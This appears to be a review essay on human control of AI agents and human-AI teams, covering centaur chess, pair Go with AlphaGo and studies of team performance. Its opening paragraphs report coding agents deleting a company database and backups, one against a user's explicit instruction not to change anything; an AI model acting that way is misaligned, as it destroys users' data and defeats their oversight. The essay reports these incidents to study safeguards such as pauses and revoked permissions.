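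A stop button doesn't help if the agent finishes before a person can press it. A coding agent in the program Cursor deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds. The human may have been allowed to step in at any moment, but had no realistic chance to do so. In such cases, the agent has to pause before the action, or the system has to make the action reversible.

Instructions given beforehand can fail too. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database even though its user had told it not to change anything. An instruction works only if the agent follows it. If the user also withdraws the agent's permission to write to the database, the agent can't change it even by mistake.

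Wang and colleagues count 81 incidents in which users could not easily pause, redirect or limit the system. In 45 of these, the user was involved in every action the system took, so frequent turns do not guarantee the user control. Public reports favour dramatic cases, so the counts cannot show how common such failures are. Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends on both the underlying model and how a company sets up the agent.

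### What happens to the user's own edits

A user can also lose control without any dramatic failure, when an agent overrides a change it didn't detect. Suppose a web agent reads a form that gives an arrival date of 3 May, and the user changes the date to 10 May while the agent is planning its next step. If the agent then fills in the whole form from what it read earlier, it puts back the old date.

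There is little evidence on how often agents cause users to lose edits, but some users worry about it. In *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (2025), most participants preferred to start the agents themselves, and only two imagined giving them more initiative. One participant explained, "You're always afraid that some changes will happen to your documents." People who expect to lose their work may hand over less of it.

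*Cassette-Editor* (2026) describes an editor for media timelines that prevents such accidents. The agent receives a version number each time it reads the document. If the user then shortens a clip, the editor rejects the agent's changes until the agent has read the new version. Only the agent can make changes while it is running, so the user has to wait for it to finish or pause. If the user edits during a pause, that run cannot continue. The history keeps both sides' changes, so the user can undo the agent's work and later restore it.

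This system makes the user and the agent take turns controlling the document, and it locks the user out during the agent's turn. The lock would be frustrating in creative work, where people often discover what they want by watching. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026), people shared a workspace with an agent while it ran. Seeing its unfinished work made them aware of design preferences they had not considered, and they expressed these by editing alongside it.

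A version check ensures that the agent has read the user's edit, but the agent could still change the date back to 3 May on its next turn. To prevent that, it also needs a rule for interpreting edits. A sensible default is to treat an edit as the user's latest instruction and, as with the toothpaste order, to ask before reversing it. Researchers could test this by having people make edits between the agent's turns, including some deliberate mistakes, and counting how many the agent keeps, questions or silently reverses.

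## What centaur chess and pair Go records show

When an AI is far stronger than its partner, the team may gain nothing from the partner's turns. In centaur chess, the usual counterexample, a human and a chess engine play as a team, mostly by consultation. The human sees the engine's advice and chooses every move, so the two never take turns. Its record is evidence about how people use their authority over a stronger adviser. In pair Go, partners do take turns, but few public games have paired people with programs.

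A weak human can also do more damage in pair Go than in centaur chess. A centaur player can always play the engine's first choice, and the team then plays as well as the engine alone with the same computer and time. In pair Go, the human has to make half of the team's moves, including those the program would have played better. The human's turns raise the team's score only if they include enough good moves that the program would have missed.

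### The chess record from 1998 to 2017

The grandmaster Garry Kasparov introduced the format, which he called advanced chess, a year after losing his 1997 match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. He and Veselin Topalov played six games in León, Spain, in June 1998. Each had an hour per game, and they could consult the engine Fritz 5 in four games and a database of past games in the other two. The match ended 3–3. Both players had the same help, so the match compared two centaurs and could not show whether either was better than Fritz alone.

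The freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 came closer to such a test. According to *Modeling the Centaur*, people could enter as a human, a program or a centaur. Grandmasters played in the first tournament, but two American amateurs who were skilled with chess software won it under the name ZackS.

| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | Kasparov against Topalov, both with engines | 3–3 |
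| 1999–2001 | Advanced chess in León | Viswanathan Anand won all three |
| 2002 | Advanced chess in León | Vladimir Kramnik beat Anand |
| 2005 | First freestyle tournament of the PAL/CSS series | ZackS won |
| 2005–2008 | Seven more tournaments in the series | Six different entries won, one of them twice |
| 2017 | Ultimate Challenge freestyle tournament | An engine, Zor, won, and the best centaur came third |

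*Modeling the Centaur* describes centaurs as the consistent winners from 2005 to 2008, when programs were already stronger than any human. The list of winners is less clear, because the second tournament went to Zorchamp, the entry of the chess computer Hydra, and the list doesn't show how much a human intervened. Entrants also brought their own computers and software, so a centaur could win because it had a better computer or chess engine.

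### Do centaurs still beat engines?

People kept saying that centaurs beat engines long after the tournaments that supported the claim. The economist Tyler Cowen and others already doubted in 2013 that centaurs still had much of an advantage. In May 2017, Kasparov was still confident that a centaur with the right operator could beat the best machines. An engine won the Ultimate Challenge that same month. A year later, the writer James Bridle claimed that even an average player with an average computer could beat the most sophisticated supercomputer.

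The dated results do not support Bridle's version. The amateurs' victory in 2005 is the closest match, but ZackS were unusually good at using software, and the engines they faced were much weaker than those of 2018. Kasparov's version is harder to test because "the right operator" could always be someone who has not played yet. The 2017 result counts against it, but that was a single tournament, and the entrants did not all have the same equipment. A fair test would give both sides identical engines and computers, let a human overrule the engine on only one side, and run for hundreds of games.

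Correspondence chess players may use engines and have days to think about each move, which might give humans more chance to contribute. But any advantage would be hard to see in the results, because most games between leading players now end in draws. If nine games in ten are drawn and one player wins all the rest, that player scores 55%, a lead of only about 35 Elo points. Frequent draws are therefore equally consistent with humans adding nothing and with humans adding something that is no longer enough to beat an opponent who also has a strong engine.

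### Good chess players are not always good centaurs

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, compared the same people's results in three kinds of tournament. In conventional chess they played alone, and in centaur chess they played with an engine. In engine chess the engine made the moves by itself, but people selected it, adjusted its settings and supervised it.

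Players who were better at conventional chess won more conventional games. In the other two formats, their skill was unrelated to success or was associated with worse results. Differences between engines did not explain who won either, because anyone could get a good one. Yet some people kept doing better than others. Krakowski and colleagues attribute this to a separate ability to work with engines, which is rare and hard to copy.

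A negative relationship could arise because strong players trust their own judgement more and overrule the engine more often. An amateur who expects to be wrong may spend the time comparing two engines or having one look deeper into a line. Players also choose to enter these tournaments, and an amateur who does may have practised with engines far more than a grandmaster who does.

A lasting difference between operators also doesn't mean that any of them improved on the engine. If one operator lowers the engine's score by 1 point and another lowers it by 5, the first will reliably finish ahead. The study shows that people affected the results, but it doesn't show that they helped.

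The finding probably applies only partly to turn-taking. A centaur player with little chess skill can leave the moves to the engine, but a club player in a tag team has to find the next move alone. Skill at the task itself should therefore matter more when partners alternate. An organisation choosing people to work with an AI would need to know which arrangement it has before deciding whether to look for experts in the task or in using the tool.

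### A program that chooses between Maia and Leela

*Modeling the Centaur* replaces the centaur with programs to measure what a human-like player could add. Maia 1900, which imitates human play, and a version of Leela without search each propose a move. If the moves differ, a selector decides which one the team plays. The opponent is the engine Stockfish.

The study first used a Leela network about as strong as Maia, and trained the selector as follows.

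1. Maia and Leela play a set of games as a team, with the current selector choosing between them.
2. Wherever they disagreed, the program tries both moves and plays each game to the end, with the current selector making the later choices.
3. The results of the two games show which move was better for this team.
4. A new selector learns from all these results, and the process starts again.

The selector sees the position but not the two proposed moves, so it has to learn where each player tends to do better.

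Each team then played 1,000 games from 500 opening positions, once with each colour. A draw counts as half a win.

| Who decides when Maia and Leela disagree | Score against Stockfish |
|---|---|
| Leela plays every move | 35.2% |
| Maia plays every move | 40.0% |
| A stronger Stockfish that looks one move deep | 47.8% |
| The same engine at its most successful depth | 50.1% |
| The learned selector | 54.4% |
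| A near-ideal selector | 79.9% |

The learned selector raised the score by about 14 percentage points over Maia alone, or roughly 100 Elo points. The near-ideal selector gained 40 percentage points, so the learned one achieved a little over a third of that. When a fair coin settled the disagreements, the team scored between Leela and Maia. Sharing moves between players with different strengths therefore improved on the better player only when a selector matched the player to the position.

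The stronger Stockfish was a surprisingly poor selector. At its greatest search depth, it would have scored 94.2% against this opponent with its own moves, but it scored only about 50% when choosing between Maia's and Leela's. The researchers attribute this to Stockfish evaluating each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, an error that deeper search did little to correct.

### What the ideal selector knew

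The near-ideal selector had information that no real player has. It simulated the game after each proposed move, using the opponent's actual program and letting the better team member play the rest, then picked the move that led to the better result. The researchers treat its 79.9% as a lower limit on what a perfect selector could achieve, because it tried only one continuation per move.

That limit applies to a selector that can foresee the opponent's replies, so part of its gain could come from foresight rather than from knowing which partner is better in which position. Suppose that two moves each win half the time, depending on what the opponent does later. A selector that can play out both games first wins whenever at least one move succeeds, which is 75% of the time if the results are independent, even though neither move was better beforehand. The 79.9% therefore probably overstates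 what a perfect judge of the two partners could add without predicting the opponent.

The researchers also looked for a simple rule in the learned selector's choices, such as giving endgames to Maia. On average, it chose Maia later in the game (about 50 half-moves in, versus 39 for Leela) and when the opponent had fewer pieces and fewer possible attacks. But the two sets of positions overlapped heavily on every feature. A simple model that added the features together chose the same player every time. A neural network that could combine them in more complicated ways scored 47%, still better than Maia alone.

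In tests on older programs, machines were better at tactics, and people were better at long-term questions such as where to put the pawns. The new study found no such clear division. Someone deciding when to trust an engine may therefore not be able to learn a short list of cases in which not to trust it.

The selector did learn something about chess. It paid more attention to pieces under attack than to other pieces, although nobody had taught it how the pieces move. But it paid no special attention to the moves Maia and Leela were about to propose. So a good selector seems to need some knowledge of the game, though it need not be a better player than its partners. This fits Krakowski and colleagues' findings about people. Everyone in their tournaments already knew how to play, so the lack of a link between rating and centaur success doesn't mean a complete beginner would do well.

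### When one partner is much stronger

After testing teams of equals, the researchers tested teams with a far stronger machine. They kept the same Maia, replaced Leela with three successively stronger networks, and strengthened the opponent to match. With the first network, both the learned selector and Stockfish did better than Leela alone, but neither did with the other two. The near-ideal selector still gained considerably with all three. It rarely chose Maia's move, which suggests that Maia offered a few very valuable moves among many poor ones.

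Such moves are hard to use because they are rare. Suppose the weaker partner's move is better than the stronger partner's in 2% of positions, by 10 points of win probability, and worse by 3 points in the rest. A selector that never makes a mistake gains an average of 0.2 points per position. Now suppose it recognises half of the good moves but picks the weaker partner's move in 5% of the other positions. It gains 0.1 points and loses 0.147, so the team would do better to ignore the weaker partner. The team gains only if the selector makes that mistake in fewer than about 3.4% of the other positions.

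Fixed turns do much worse. If the weaker partner plays on every one of its turns, each of those turns loses an average of 2.74 points, because 98% of its moves are worse. An AI that can only adapt to its partner can reduce this loss, as EXP did for Maia, but it cannot produce a gain unless the partner's good moves become much more frequent or more valuable.

No people took part in these games. Maia shares some documented human habits, such as a tendency to capture and give check, but people can also explain a move or say when they are unsure. A selector that could use this information might recognise more of the rare good moves. The learned selectors were trained for one particular team and opponent, so a new partner would require new training.

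### The Wuzhen pair game

The best-known human-AI game with true alternation took place in Wuzhen, China, on 26 May 2017. Gu Li, an eight-time world champion, and one copy of AlphaGo played Black. Lian Xiao, who held two of China's main titles, and another copy played White. The players moved in the order Gu Li, Lian Xiao, Black's AlphaGo, White's AlphaGo. White won when Black resigned after 220 moves, 55 by each player.

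Because the order of play was fixed, Lian always moved directly after Gu and had the first chance to exploit Gu's mistakes. Black's AlphaGo always moved directly after Lian and had the first chance to exploit Lian's mistakes. The order favoured Black in this respect, since AlphaGo was a stronger player than Lian, but Black still lost.

The partners could not discuss their plans, and CGTN's *What happens when AlphaGo becomes a human Go player's teammate?* (2017) reports that this caused trouble within 20 minutes. After about 30 stones, both men began hesitating for long periods because AlphaGo's moves broke with Go tradition. Lian used up his hour of thinking time and then had one minute per move.

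The American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Pair and Team Go wrap up* (2017) describes a more harmonious partnership, in which AlphaGo and its partners agreed with each other's moves but sometimes surprised each other. It was adapted from a report by DeepMind, which had an interest in presenting the partnership as successful. Both accounts can be partly right, because a professional may accept that an odd move is good without knowing how to follow it up. AlphaGo's estimated win probability before and after each human move would have shown how often it really agreed.

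Lian later discussed the game with two other professionals. He said he had set out to understand how AlphaGo thought but had perhaps dragged it towards his own ideas. The players agreed that White had fallen well behind early, and one attributed White's comeback to a small mistake by Gu in a fight near the end. If they were right, the humans' errors largely decided the game, much as Maia's errors accounted for most of the lost win probability in tag-team chess.

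### AlphaGo's offer to resign

After move 198, Black's AlphaGo proposed on its turn to resign. Its human partner, Gu Li, had the final say in this joint decision and refused. The game archive *AlphaGo* records that he agreed only when AlphaGo proposed it again some moves later.

Gu had a sensible reason to play on even if AlphaGo's estimate was accurate by its own standard. AlphaGo learned to evaluate positions from games between very strong players, including itself, but White's next human move would come from a man with one minute to think. A position that is hopeless against AlphaGo alone may still offer chances when a tired human makes every second move for the other side.

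The same argument works against Black, because Gu could make mistakes too. An estimate for this game would have needed a model of both humans, including how much time each had left. Black also risked little by continuing because it was already losing, whereas resigning would have given up whatever chance remained. In a task where continuing costs money or puts someone at risk, the partner who wants to stop would have a stronger case.

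### Other pair games with Go programs

In October 2017, the program DeepZenGo played in a similar event in Tokyo. The Japan Pair Go Association's *Go AI Research and Goodwill Match by the Pair Go Format* (2017) lists Hsieh Yimin and Iyama Yuta on one side and Yu Zhiying and Ke Jie on the other, with DeepZenGo as a partner for each side. The two humans on each side counted as one player and alternated moves with the program. They could discuss their moves freely.

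In this arrangement, the people consult each other and also take turns with the program. Two people who talk may catch each other's mistakes and work out the purpose of the program's last move, which Gu and Lian each had to do alone. But the event was not a serious test of the idea. *The Power Report (Part 2 of 3)* (Power, 2017) describes it as lighthearted, with the players occasionally bursting into laughter. The Chinese side, Yu and Ke, won, and they beat the same opponents again the next day in a match without the program.

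A longer series paired professionals from China's women's league with the program Tianrang. A reply in Fairbairn's forum thread *AI assistance* describes four stages with 16 players each, all using the same version of the program. Each stage was a knockout, so the series had 60 games in total, and each stage had a different winner. Four different winners would be likely even if the 16 entrants differed moderately in skill, so the result doesn't show that the human partner didn't matter.

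*DeepZenGo wins all-AI go competition* (Okun, 2017) reports a related 2017 match in which the professional Kong Jie chose the program CGI to consult and lost to DeepZenGo. DeepZenGo had just won a tournament in which CGI was a runner-up. We can't tell from one result whether Kong made CGI weaker or made it stronger, but not by enough to close the gap.

The pair Go games cannot show whether a human and AlphaGo together play better than AlphaGo alone, because no pair faced AlphaGo without a human partner. Both sides had the same program, so the results reflect differences between the human partners, and perhaps luck. One game is also too few to establish a small difference between the humans. If one pair would win 55% of games against another in the long run, they would need to play about 400 games before its lead was twice the standard error, a common minimum for ruling out chance.

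Exhibition games can show how people react to sharing control with an AI. Google quotes Gu as expecting to learn from AlphaGo's surprising moves, and Lian as comparing the program to a human from several hundred years in the future. Both men found the partnership worthwhile, although one of them lost. A person may want to keep taking turns to learn or for enjoyment, even if the program would score better alone.

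### Human-AI teams outside board games

Many more experiments have compared the human alone, the AI alone and the two together, a comparison the pair games lack. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 of these experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, the researchers expressed each difference as Hedges' $g$, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

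| Comparison | Average difference ($g$) |
|---|---|
| Team against the human alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| Team against the better of the two, where the human was better | +0.46 |
| Team against the better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with AI's help, but the team did worse than its stronger member alone. The last two rows are the most relevant to working with a far stronger machine. When the AI was better than the human, the team did clearly worse than the AI alone. The human still did much better with the AI than without it ($g = 0.74$), so the AI's help is worthwhile wherever the human has to stay involved.

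Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with experiments that used the same kind of interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

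If the human's errors and the AI's errors were independent, at least one of them would be right about 88% of the time on the hotel reviews and 95% on the birds, and an ideal selector would match those rates. The people judging birds achieved most of the possible gain, while those judging reviews had more to gain but gained nothing, much like the lopsided chess teams.

The result applies only indirectly to turn-taking, because in more than 95% of the systems the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, as in centaur chess. Under strict alternation, people can't reject the AI's good moves, but they also can't use its advice on their own turns. Only three experiments divided the task between the human and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive ($g = 0.22$), but with so few experiments the true effect could easily be zero or negative.

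The kind of task also mattered. Teams lost performance when they chose from a fixed set of options ($g = -0.27$). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive ($g = 0.19$) but not significantly different from zero. Creative work often lets each partner do a different part, whereas in most of the decision tasks both gave a complete answer to the same question. Chess and Go moves are choices from a fixed set, so the board-game records may underestimate what a weaker partner can add to a shared document.

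The experiments varied so much that the averages are a poor guide to any particular team. They also left out tasks that one partner could not do alone, such as the phone repairs in which only the user can press the buttons. The AI systems date from 2023 or earlier. As AI improves, it will be the better partner on more tasks, and adding a human lowered performance on tasks where the AI was better.

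*Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, from the Max Planck Society, describes a newer and more favourable result. It comes from a single study, rather than a synthesis, of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that combined several people and several AI systems were more accurate than people alone or AI alone, because people and AI made different kinds of errors that partly cancelled out. A weaker contributor's mistake does limited harm in these groups because it is only one answer among many. When partners alternate moves, nobody can outvote a bad move, and the team has to continue from the position it leaves.
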